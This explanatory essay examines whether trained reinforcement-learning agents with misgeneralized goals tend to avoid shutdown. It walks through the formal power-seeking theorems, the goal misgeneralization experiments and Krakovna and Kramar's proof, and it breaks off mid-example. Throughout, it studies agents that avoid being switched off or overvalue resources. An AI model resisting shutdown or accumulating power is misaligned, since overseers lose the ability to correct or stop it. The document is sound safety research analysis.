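# Are trained agents with misgeneralized goals likely to seek power?

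## What is the question, and what does one need to know to follow it?

In AI safety research, power-seeking means behaviour by which an AI system keeps or widens its ability to get things done, for instance by gathering resources or preventing people from switching it off. The worry is that a system with an aim its designers did not intend might resist correction, because it can pursue almost any aim better if it is still running. Whether real systems behave like this depends on what they learn in training. Developers mostly give feedback on a system's behaviour rather than writing its aims in code, and they find out afterwards what it learned.

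Part of the worry has been stated mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied environments in which an agent (any system that chooses actions) can be shut down. They proved that in many of these, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open, and so to stay on. But the theorems are about agents that act optimally, and the paper leaves agents produced by training to future work. A trained agent need not be optimal at anything, including the task its trainers rewarded. Its goal is also not drawn at random from all possible goals, because training favours some over others. If training reliably favoured the minority of goals that are compatible with being switched off, the result about most goals would have little bearing on trained agents.

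In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) of DeepMind considered only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They proved, under a list of assumptions, that most of these goals still favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Judging these assumptions requires knowing some terms from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

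In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent, usually a neural network, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Theorists model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

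For example, a robot might be in a hallway with a workshop at one end and the robot's off switch on the wall. This MDP has three states: hallway, workshop and off. In the hallway, the robot can enter the workshop or press the switch, and either action succeeds with probability 1. (A more realistic model might give the workshop door a one in ten chance of sticking.) In the workshop, the robot can only stay, and once it is off, nothing further happens. A reward function assigns a number to each state, say 0 to the hallway, 1 to the workshop and 5 to off. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and here the only choice is what to do in the hallway.

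Pressing the switch earns 5, once. Entering the workshop earns 1 at every step, for ever, and the total is infinite. Infinite totals are no use for comparing policies. Lecture notes from a university course, MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), give the example of one policy that earns 1 per step and another that earns 2: the second is plainly better, yet both add up to infinity. The standard remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Counting from the first step after the choice, the workshop is then worth

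1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5 that comes to 2, so the optimal policy presses the switch for a reward of 5. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 10, so the optimal policy enters the workshop. The two options tie at γ = 0.8. "Optimal" therefore always means optimal for a particular reward function and discount factor.

The term "reward function" has two uses in this literature that are easy to confuse. During training, the reward function is the signal the algorithm uses to adjust the network. In the theorems, a reward function represents the agent's goal, and an agent has goal R if it acts as an optimal policy for R would. The two functions may not match, because a network can score well on the training reward without having that reward function stored inside it. Krakovna and Kramar therefore allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward.

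### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The standard demonstration of such a mismatch uses a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. It saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, which a program generated so that memorizing a route would not help. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

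The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The feedback in training had been correct throughout, since the agent got its 10 points only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level.

Either "go right" or "go to the wall" could explain the agent's behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which supported "go right". The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. One training run on one correct reward had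 thus produced two different proxies within a single network, going right and reaching the wall, which makes it hard to say that a trained agent has a single goal.

The coin did have some effect on where the agent went, since the agent missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved behaviour at test time. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right generalized correctly when it continued learning in the changed levels, without any reward information there. Goal misgeneralization in this game is therefore not inevitable. It happened because the training levels were consistent with more than one goal, and the network learned the wrong one.

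Langosco and colleagues got similar results in other environments. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The case closest to power-seeking is a maze with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earned reward and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. It had learned to overvalue a resource. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest that the same could happen on a larger scale, since many real tasks require resources and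 training on them could consistently reinforce acquiring more.

The name "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper that counts Krakovna among its authors. On their definition it occurs when three things hold in the test situation:

- the model is capable of achieving the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
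- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Provisionally, a model is "capable" of a task if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as doing that task well.

The capability condition excludes agents that can no longer act competently. One of the paper's examples is an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The penalties were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

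The change in situation can also be an ordinary one, such as a longer episode. In another example, an agent in a small grid world collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Shah and colleagues also found a case without reinforcement learning. They prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples that each included requests for the values of two unknowns before the sum was done. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded "What's 6?"

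Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that does not depend on the system having any internal representation of a goal, or any "desire" to pursue one. Langosco and colleagues use a different definition, also based on behaviour. They ask whether a path through the environment is better explained by a policy that is optimizing some reward or by some unoptimized rule. In a test on constructed paths, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an optimizer produced a path leading straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. Krakovna and Kramar make a stronger assumption, which the CoinRun result does not establish. They assume that the agent has internal representations of the outcomes it favours and disfavours, and that one can treat these as a reward function.

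It also gives little information about how often goals misgeneralize. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. Their framework also does not predict which of the goals that fit the training data an agent will learn. That depends on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

### Why shutdown is the test case

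An agent that runs past coins does no harm, but some argue that a more capable agent with the wrong goal would be dangerous. That argument usually relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, best known from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis describes a tendency and allows for goals and situations in which these aims are useless.

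Self-preservation is the first example on Bostrom's list. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often do more for that goal by being around later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and add that for such a goal survival matters only until the coffee arrives. Goals that extend further into the future give longer-lasting reasons to survive. An agent can also lack such a reason. With a reward of 5 for being off and a γ of 0.5, the rational choice for the hallway robot is to press the switch. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so it may have little reason to protect any one copy as long as something with the same goals carries on.

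Theorists like shutdown as a test case partly because it is simple to analyse. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more of it. Comparing money with influence on this scale would be hard, but an agent that is off has exactly one future and no choice about it, so shutdown clearly ranks low. In an MDP, shutdown is also a single action leading to a single state, so one can ask precisely which reward functions favour it. Shutdown matters in practice too, because people would switch a system off if other ways of correcting it failed. However, an agent can avoid being switched off without gaining control over anybody, so the claim that it would also seek such control needs a separate argument.

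### Probable and predictive

The title of the DeepMind paper borrows two words from Rohin Shah, a lead author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. Shah says that a notion of "objective" should be *probable* and *predictive* if it is to support an argument about AI risk. It is probable if there is good reason to think the system will have an objective in that sense, and predictive if someone who knows the objective can work out what the system will do in new situations.

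It is hard to define "objective" so that trained agents have one and knowing it lets us predict what they will do in new situations. If it means the reward function used in training, every agent trained by reinforcement learning has one, but it gives the wrong prediction for CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but ran to the end of the level when the coin was moved. If it means a simple goal that the agent pursues in every situation it could ever meet, knowing it would let us predict a great deal, but there is no strong argument that deep learning has to produce such goals. If it means any function that the agent's behaviour in training maximizes, a well-trained agent plausibly has an objective, but it has too many for us to predict its behaviour. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both qualify, and they imply different behaviour once the coin is moved.

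Krakovna and Kramar start from this last notion. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. If nearly all of these functions lead to the same choice in a new situation, nobody needs to know which one the agent has learned. Although they clearly differ on where to run in a new CoinRun level, Krakovna and Kramar proved that, under their assumptions, most of them lead to the same choice about shutdown.

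The result assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, and that the agent faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation from which it can reach no state it saw in training. If γ is high enough, the agent will then avoid shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of states it can reach and keep returning to forever. The guaranteed minimum is 90% with nine such states and 50% with only one.

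## What did the earlier power-seeking theorems prove?

Turner and colleagues understood power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they had to quantify before they could prove anything about it. In an MDP, the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent can achieve one goal. It is the largest discounted total of reward R that any policy can collect from state s onwards. Averaging it over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent is in that state when its goal could be any of them.

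The plain average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already is, which the agent can do nothing about, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition corrects for both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step.

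The definition uses the best policy that exists, not the best one the agent knows about, so it can produce odd results. For example, there is a policy of picking the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and define a variant based on the policies an agent would come up with, but their theorems use the original definition.

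### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In their main example, slightly simplified here, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down. Each room has a near corner and a far corner. In the left room, the agent can stay in the near corner indefinitely, but from the far corner it must immediately return to the near one. In the right room, it can stay in either corner. Shutdown is permanent, and the agent collects the shutdown state's reward at every later step, whereas the hallway robot got its reward for being off only once.

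Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If the shutdown state's reward is r, its optimal value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, so the shutdown state's POWER is the average of r, or 1/2. From the near corner of the right room, the agent can pick the better of two corners and stay there, so that corner's POWER is the average of the better of two uniform draws, or 2/3. The near corner of the left room has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 at γ = 0.5. This is lower than in the right room because, when the far corner is the better one, the agent can be there only every other step.

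These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If the agent's only possible goal is to be off, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that holds whatever reward distribution one starts from, and found one by relabelling states.

Take any reward function for which going left is strictly better than going right, and swap the rewards of the two rooms, corner for corner. Whatever the agent can do in the left room, it can also do in the right room, so:

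new value of right ≥ old value of left > old value of right ≥ new value of left.

After the swap, going right is strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner, because swapping again recovers the original. So at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. The right room also has an option with no counterpart on the left, staying in the far corner, so for some sets of rewards, strictly more reward functions favour right than left.

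There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting within orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by rearranging its values among the states. A comparison is true for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree, so an even split counts as "most".

The swapping argument works at any discount factor, but only if one part of the environment contains an exact copy of another, which is rare outside toy examples. The result about shutdown avoids this requirement by considering very patient agents, which maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Only where they end up affects this average. If there is at least one other place where the agent can stay forever, swapping that place's reward with the shutdown state's shows that most reward functions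 make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, ending up elsewhere requires never entering it.

Which final states an agent can reach depends on how the states are defined. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this issue in an interview with Turner, using Pac-Man as an example. If the game-over screen shows the final score or the final board, there are many different endings, and most of them require surviving for a while. Turner agreed that if every game ended on the same screen, very patient agents would not necessarily tend to stay alive, and that they would be a poor model of what smart agents would do. He suggested looking instead at agents with a discount factor slightly below 1. That is a reasonable fix, but the 2021 paper left the link between optimality for these agents and optimality for very patient ones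 to future work.

The action that leads to more power is also not always optimal for most goals. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend a step upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade adds power but wastes time for most destinations. Turner and colleagues calculated a similar result in a small environment, where one action led to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet with uniform random rewards the first action was optimal only a third of the time. The action that leads to more power is optimal for most goals at a fork, where the actions lead to separate sets of final situations and one set contains a copy of the other. The choice of whether to shut down is usually a fork of this kind.

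Turner also said in the interview that the paper alone should not significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk, because it covers only optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely. The follow-up paper removed the restriction to optimal policies.

### Pac-Man without optimality

The property that matters, according to Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, is not that an agent chooses well but that its choices can be redirected. They start with a stripped-down Pac-Man. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The agent gives one of these outcomes a utility of 10, another 5 and the third 0, which makes six possible arrangements:

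| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

An optimal agent dies in the two arrangements where the ghost has the highest utility and survives in the other four. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's in each of those two arrangements produces all four of the others.

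Now suppose the agent always picks the outcome with the lowest utility. It dies in the two arrangements that give the ghost 0 and survives in the other four, so it still survives in most of them. A third agent chooses at random but is exponentially more likely to pick outcomes with higher utility (Boltzmann rationality). With the settings in the paper, it dies 99.3% of the time when the ghost is worth 10, 0.7% of the time when the ghost is worth 5, and almost never when the ghost is worth 0, so death is again more likely than survival in only two of the six arrangements.

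A satisficer settles for any outcome that is good enough. Suppose it picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3, which are always the ones worth 10 and 5. If the ghost is worth 0, the agent is certain to survive. In the other four arrangements, it has an even chance of dying. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two arrangements, and death is never more likely than survival. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers this case because ties count for neither side, so the satisficer still "tends" to survive in their sense.

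All these rules depend on an outcome only through its utility, so swapping two outcomes' utilities also swaps the choices. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the same kind of majority holds for any rule based only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the larger set of options contains relabelled copies of the smaller one. The rule doesn't have to involve utilities. Suppose an agent has a dial with six settings and dies only on setting 1. Most settings then lead to survival, because one can turn the dial from 1 to any of the other five. The argument fails for an agent that goes to the ghost on every setting.

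### The counting proof

In the general version, θ is whatever we can vary about a decision procedure, such as the utilities or the reward function. A and B are two sets of outcomes, here {ghost} and {cherry, apple}, and p(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in A when its setting is θ. The orbit of θ is the set of all its rearrangements, like the six rows of the table.

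The definition of "most" now includes a number n. B is chosen over A for most settings, with factor n, if every orbit has at least n times as many settings with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) as with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ).

A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if each orbit has n rearrangements, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions:

- applied to any setting in the orbit that makes A more likely than B, each rearrangement produces a setting that makes B more likely than A;
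- every setting produced in this way is one the procedure allows;
- two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even when they start from different ones.

The theorem is that an n-fold retargetable procedure chooses B over A for most settings, with factor n. Suppose that k settings in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to each of them gives k different settings that favour B, because a rearrangement never sends two settings to the same one. Applying φ₂ gives another k, and by the third condition none of these were in the first batch. All n rearrangements together give n × k different settings that favour B, so the orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, which gives the four survival rows.

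The third condition is easy to overlook, but the two-to-one majority can fail without it. Turner and Tadepalli constructed a decision rule for the same three outcomes in which three arrangements favour the ghost, and each of the two swaps turns all three into arrangements that favour fruit. These six redirections produce only three different arrangements, so the orbit splits three to three.

The theorem also strengthens the earlier result about shutdown. In the environment with two rooms, a patient agent can stay forever in three places besides the shutdown state: the near corner on the left and both corners on the right. In general, with n such places, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. Here that is three-quarters, whereas the 2021 paper guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli remark that in the full Pac-Man game, perhaps only one reward function in a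 million makes it optimal to die immediately.

### What "tends to" means

Such fractions are shares of the possible reward arrangements, so they don't forecast what a particular trained agent will do. Suppose a developer trains an agent a thousand times, always with a reward of 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. If the training works, the agent will run into the ghost nearly every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two-to-one majority for survival is over the six ways of arranging the rewards, not over repeated runs with one arrangement. Any randomness between runs is already part of p(A | θ), which is a probability for a single fixed θ.

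Turning the majority into a probability also requires an assumption about how likely each arrangement is. Turner and colleagues note that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. Developers choose rewards with a purpose. The 2021 paper responds that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but counting rearrangements can't establish how hard such rewards are to design. Krakovna and Kramar face a different form of the same question because they count goals that fit an agent's training rather than rewards a developer might choose.

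The majority also depends on what the goals can be about. On AXRP, Turner described a result for goals that assign a value to the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, such goals produce no tendency, because as many of them favour going left as going right in every situation. The tendency reappears if the goals depend only on the observations.

### Montezuma's Revenge

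To move closer to trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli analysed *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Learning algorithms struggle with the game because rewards are rare. The player starts in a room with one key and needs that key to get out.

In one example, an agent's first move can be up, down, left, right or jump. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" for most reward functions, by four to one. If every action except "down" leads to death, this agent tends to die, while an agent that chooses by long-term outcome tends to go down and live. Both tendencies follow from the same kind of counting. The theorem compares larger and smaller sets, and it applies to power only when the larger set consists of outcomes that the agent needs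 power to reach.

The only learning algorithm they proved to be retargetable is a simple one for choosing this first move. For 100 rounds, it usually takes the action that has looked best so far and sometimes explores at random. Afterwards, it always takes the action that looked best. It can miss the best action only by never trying it, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, where ε is the proportion of exploratory moves. If ε is 0.1, this is about 8%. Because the algorithm nearly always finds the best action, changing which action is best changes what it learns, and the four-to-one majority also holds for this algorithm.

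Next they asked whether an agent would leave the first room if it could bring about any screen it liked at step 1,000 and picked the one with the highest reward. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, since the score, the inventory and the surroundings can all vary. If there are n times as many, rounded down, the reward functions that lead the agent to leave outnumber those that lead it to stay by n to one. But a reward function that can give any number to any screen would usually look like random noise to a person. So they also considered rewards based only on the items the agent holds at the end, with one value for each type of item. Inside the room the agent can get only the key, while outside it can get a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the others shows that leaving is optimal for three times as many of these reward functions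 as staying.

These agents are ideal maximizers that already know how to get everywhere. A real algorithm has to discover what is outside the room before a reward there can affect it. Turner and Tadepalli infer that DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never does, because it scored zero in published experiments and so never picked up the first key. DQN therefore receives zero reward at every step, whether a sword is worth 2 points or 2,000. Swapping the items' values doesn't change what it learns, so no reward function based on items can get it to leave the room. This means DQN is not retargetable here, and the theorem does not apply to it.

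Some algorithms can also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If such an algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room, the key must have been worth more than the sword. If the two values were swapped, it would train an agent that goes to get the sword instead. A better explorer is more retargetable because more of the possible rewards affect what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore to be even more retargetable, since it remembers how to return to places it has found and can probably explore the whole level.

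The argument is worrying because skill and retargetability are linked. Developers want training methods that can teach an agent many tasks, and the results of such a method change with the reward. Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that the agents of the time were safe in this respect only because they could not learn action sequences complex enough to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

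### Proof, speculation and exceptions

The paper proves the counting theorem. It also proves the majority results for rules based on expected utility, for the simple learner, and for the ideal maximizers in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The main text describes its analysis of the game as "semi-formal", and the proofs are in an appendix. The paper does not prove that any deep reinforcement learning algorithm is retargetable in the game. Its evidence that DQN is not retargetable there comes from published scores, the algorithm that explores three more rooms is hypothetical, and the claim that Go-Explore is retargetable is an expectation.

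Turner and Tadepalli label two further steps as speculation. One is that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The other is that a highly trained agent may pursue goals represented inside its network, and that different reward functions would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If both hold, advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Turner has since rejected this line of work. Even in 2022, the paper stated that its results did not prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world, and it listed three situations in which they are not concerning or do not apply:

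- The AI is aligned with human interests. People might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation, for example.
- The AI's decision-making is not retargetable.
- The AI's decision-making is retargetable only over actions, as in the choice of a first move, and not over final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider this less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

They also did not see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent can only partly observe. Most real settings are more like these environments than like Pac-Man's maze.

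## How does the DeepMind proof extend the result to trained agents?

Krakovna and Kramar apply Turner and Tadepalli's majority theorem to an agent that has finished training. They hold the training reward fixed and vary the goal the agent learned from it, so "most" now means most of the goals that fit the same behaviour in training.

The short proof assumes the majority theorem, adds three propositions about states an agent can return to, and then swaps the rewards of two states.

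### Goals that fit the training

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. A reward function θ gives each state s a reward r(s). Developers train the agent on a reward function θ*, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that training succeeds, meaning that the agent acts optimally for θ* in the states it visits during training.

The proof divides the states into two groups. S_train contains every state the agent visited in training, and S_ood ("ood" stands for "out of distribution") contains the rest. In CoinRun, every state in S_train has the coin at the right-hand end of the level. A state with the coin anywhere else is in S_ood, even if its platforms and enemies look familiar, because the division doesn't depend on how similar a state is to those visited in training.

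A reward function θ belongs to the training-compatible goal set, G_T, if the trained agent takes the best available action according to θ in every state in S_train. The set includes "reach the coin", "reach the end of the level", and a function that rewards reaching the coin in every training level but standing still in any level where the coin is not at the end.

As the last example shows, under the definition, a goal in G_T must fit what the agent did in S_train but can assign any rewards to the states in S_ood. Shuffling the rewards of any goal in G_T among these unvisited states therefore produces another goal in G_T. The rest of the proof depends on this property.

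The shuffling step assumes that the agent could not have reached the shuffled states from its training states. Suppose one training level had a side door that the agent never opened, and the door led to an unvisited state. If the shuffle gave that state a huge reward, ignoring the door would have been a mistake, and the new goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour.

As before, having the goal θ means acting optimally for θ, and this now includes states that the agent has never seen.

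### The shutdown setting

The agent is now in a new state, s_new, which belongs to S_ood. One of its actions leads with certainty to a terminal state, s_term, where the agent is off. This state is in S_ood too, so the agent never entered it during training. All its other actions lead somewhere else. S_reach is the set of all states that the agent can reach from s_new, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that none of them are in S_train. They also assume that no state has a negative reward.

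CoinRun is the paper's example of such a complete break with training. If a level starts with the coin in the middle, the agent can't reach any state in that level where the coin is untouched at the right-hand end.

The agent collects the shutdown reward once, as the hallway robot did, whereas in the environment with two rooms it collected that reward at every later step. Shutting down therefore has a total value of γ × r(s_term), with the reward discounted by γ because it arrives one step later. The agent can collect rewards from other states more than once. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power-seeking theorems from reinforcement learning generally assume that an agent maximizes, or has been trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards from separate moments. That assumption makes repeated visits valuable in this proof.

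### States the agent can return to

A state is recurrent if some policy that starts there is certain to return to it. The simplest example is a room where the agent can stay. The three corridors on a guard's route are also recurrent, since the guard returns to each one on every round. A ledge that the agent can only fall off is not recurrent.

The agent must be able to reach the state s_rec from s_new, as well as keep returning to it once there. The plans for doing these two things may conflict, because a policy in an MDP gives one rule for each state and keeps no record of which plan the agent is following. For example, if the route to the guard's corridors passes through a lobby, the plan for getting there might require turning left in the lobby while the plan for patrolling requires turning right.

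Krakovna and Kramar's Proposition 1 shows that a plan for reaching s_rec and a plan for returning to it can always be combined into a "reach-and-revisit" policy. The agent follows the returning plan in every state from which that plan is certain to lead to s_rec, and follows the reaching plan everywhere else. Once the agent switches to the returning plan, it never switches back, because if the returning plan could lead to a state from which it might not reach s_rec, it would not have been certain to reach s_rec from the earlier state.

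The proof of the proposition assumes that some policy gets from s_new to s_rec with probability 1. The later steps would still hold without this assumption if γ were higher, because even a 10% chance of unlimited visits gives an unlimited expected number of visits.

The next quantity measures how much these visits are worth. Krakovna and Kramar define the expected discounted visit count as

V = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × 1(s_t = s_rec) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

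Here s_t is the agent's state after t steps, and 1(s_t = s_rec) equals 1 if that state is s_rec and 0 otherwise. E is the average over any randomness in the environment when the agent follows the reach-and-revisit policy. V counts the visits to s_rec, with later visits counting for less, so together they are worth V times as much as a single visit on the first step.

If the agent can enter a room in one step and stay there, as the hallway robot can with the workshop, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. If the door sticks one time in ten and the agent has to try again, V falls to about 9.89.

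Proposition 2 is that V grows without limit as γ approaches 1. As γ rises, the weight on each visit rises towards 1, so V approaches the plain number of visits, which is infinite for a recurrent state, one the agent keeps returning to. The proof uses the monotone convergence theorem to take the limit inside an infinite sum, which is valid because the terms are never negative and only increase with γ, while the policy stays the same. Each recurrent state therefore has a threshold, γ*, above which V is greater than 1.

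### Swapping two rewards

Proposition 3 contains the main idea. Suppose that shutdown is optimal in s_new for some goal θ, and choose a reachable recurrent state s_rec whose threshold is below γ. Since shutdown is optimal, it must be at least as good as the reach-and-revisit policy:

γ r(s_term) ≥ γ r(s_rec) V > γ r(s_rec)

The middle expression is the reward the agent would collect from its visits to s_rec alone. The policy's total can't be lower than this, because no reward collected on the way is negative. The last step uses V > 1. So r(s_term) is larger than r(s_rec), which means a goal can favour shutdown only if it assigns more reward to being off than to being in s_rec.

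Now swap the two rewards and leave everything else alone. Call the new goal θ′, and let r still stand for the old rewards. Under θ′, each visit to s_rec pays the old shutdown reward, and shutting down pays the old reward of s_rec. The reach-and-revisit policy is then worth at least

γ r(s_term) V > γ r(s_term) > γ r(s_rec),

and γ r(s_rec) is exactly what shutting down is worth under θ′. Shutdown is no longer optimal, because the larger reward has moved to the place where the agent can collect it repeatedly.

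The strict inequalities fail only for a goal that gives 0 to shutdown and to everything else the agent can reach. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any action. The paper does not discuss this case.

The swap does not work in reverse. If a goal makes the agent avoid shutdown, swapping the same two rewards may not change its choice, because a modest reward collected many times can add up to more than a large one collected once.

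### From one swap to a majority

There is one such swap for each of the n reachable recurrent states whose threshold is below γ. By Theorem 2, the agent's choice in s_new is n-fold retargetable from shutdown to the other actions if n is at least 1 and the agent cannot reach any training state from s_new. The proof consists of checking that the three conditions of the majority theorem hold.

*Each swap turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that avoids it.* This is Proposition 3.

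*Each swap produces a goal that is still in G_T.* The agent cannot reach any training state from s_new, so every recurrent state it can reach is unvisited in training, as is s_term. The swap therefore changes rewards only in S_ood, where a training-compatible goal can have any rewards.

*Different swaps never produce the same goal.* If a goal favours shutdown, s_term has a higher reward than any of the n recurrent states. The swap moves that reward to one of the recurrent states, so the location of the highest reward identifies which swap was used. Undoing that swap recovers the original goal.

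The majority theorem implies that every orbit within G_T contains at least n times as many goals that avoid shutdown as goals that favour it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit avoid shutdown. Ties don't weaken this bound, since Proposition 3 also covers goals for which shutdown is only tied for best.

A shorter argument gives the same fraction. Shutdown can be optimal only if s_term has the largest reward among the n + 1 states made up of s_term and the n recurrent states. If n + 1 different rewards are assigned to these states at random, s_term gets the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 recurrent states, shutdown is therefore optimal at most 1% of the time.

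The number n also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world. A room the agent can walk around in counts as one recurrent state if the modeller treats it as a single place, but as ten if the modeller divides it into ten squares.

The assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from G_T turns these shares into a probability. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that this assumption needs care when there are infinitely many reward functions, and that Krakovna and Kramar don't define it exactly. He suggests limiting the size of the rewards and rounding them, which leaves a finite number of goals. The bound then carries over, because if at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit avoids shutdown, so does at least n/(n + 1) of the whole set.

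A weaker assumption would also be enough, namely that each goal is exactly as likely as its rearrangements within G_T, even if goals in different orbits have very different probabilities. Tarsney uses a similar condition in his work on power-seeking to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals. He calls a probability distribution "symmetric" if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability of an assignment. Ignorance about the goal of Krakovna and Kramar's agent is only partial, since its behaviour in training rules out some goals but gives no information about how the learned goal ranks the unvisited states.

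The probability also applies only if the agent is in the shutdown setting. Thorstad notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that such settings are common, or that an agent in one would be doing anything catastrophic.

### A robot with three rooms

Suppose the hallway robot is now in a building it has never visited. From the new hallway it can press an off switch, or it can step into the kitchen, the garage or the attic and stay there forever. With γ = 0.9, each room is worth ten times its reward, while being off is worth its reward once. (Strictly, one should multiply all four totals by γ for the first step, but this makes no difference to the comparison.)

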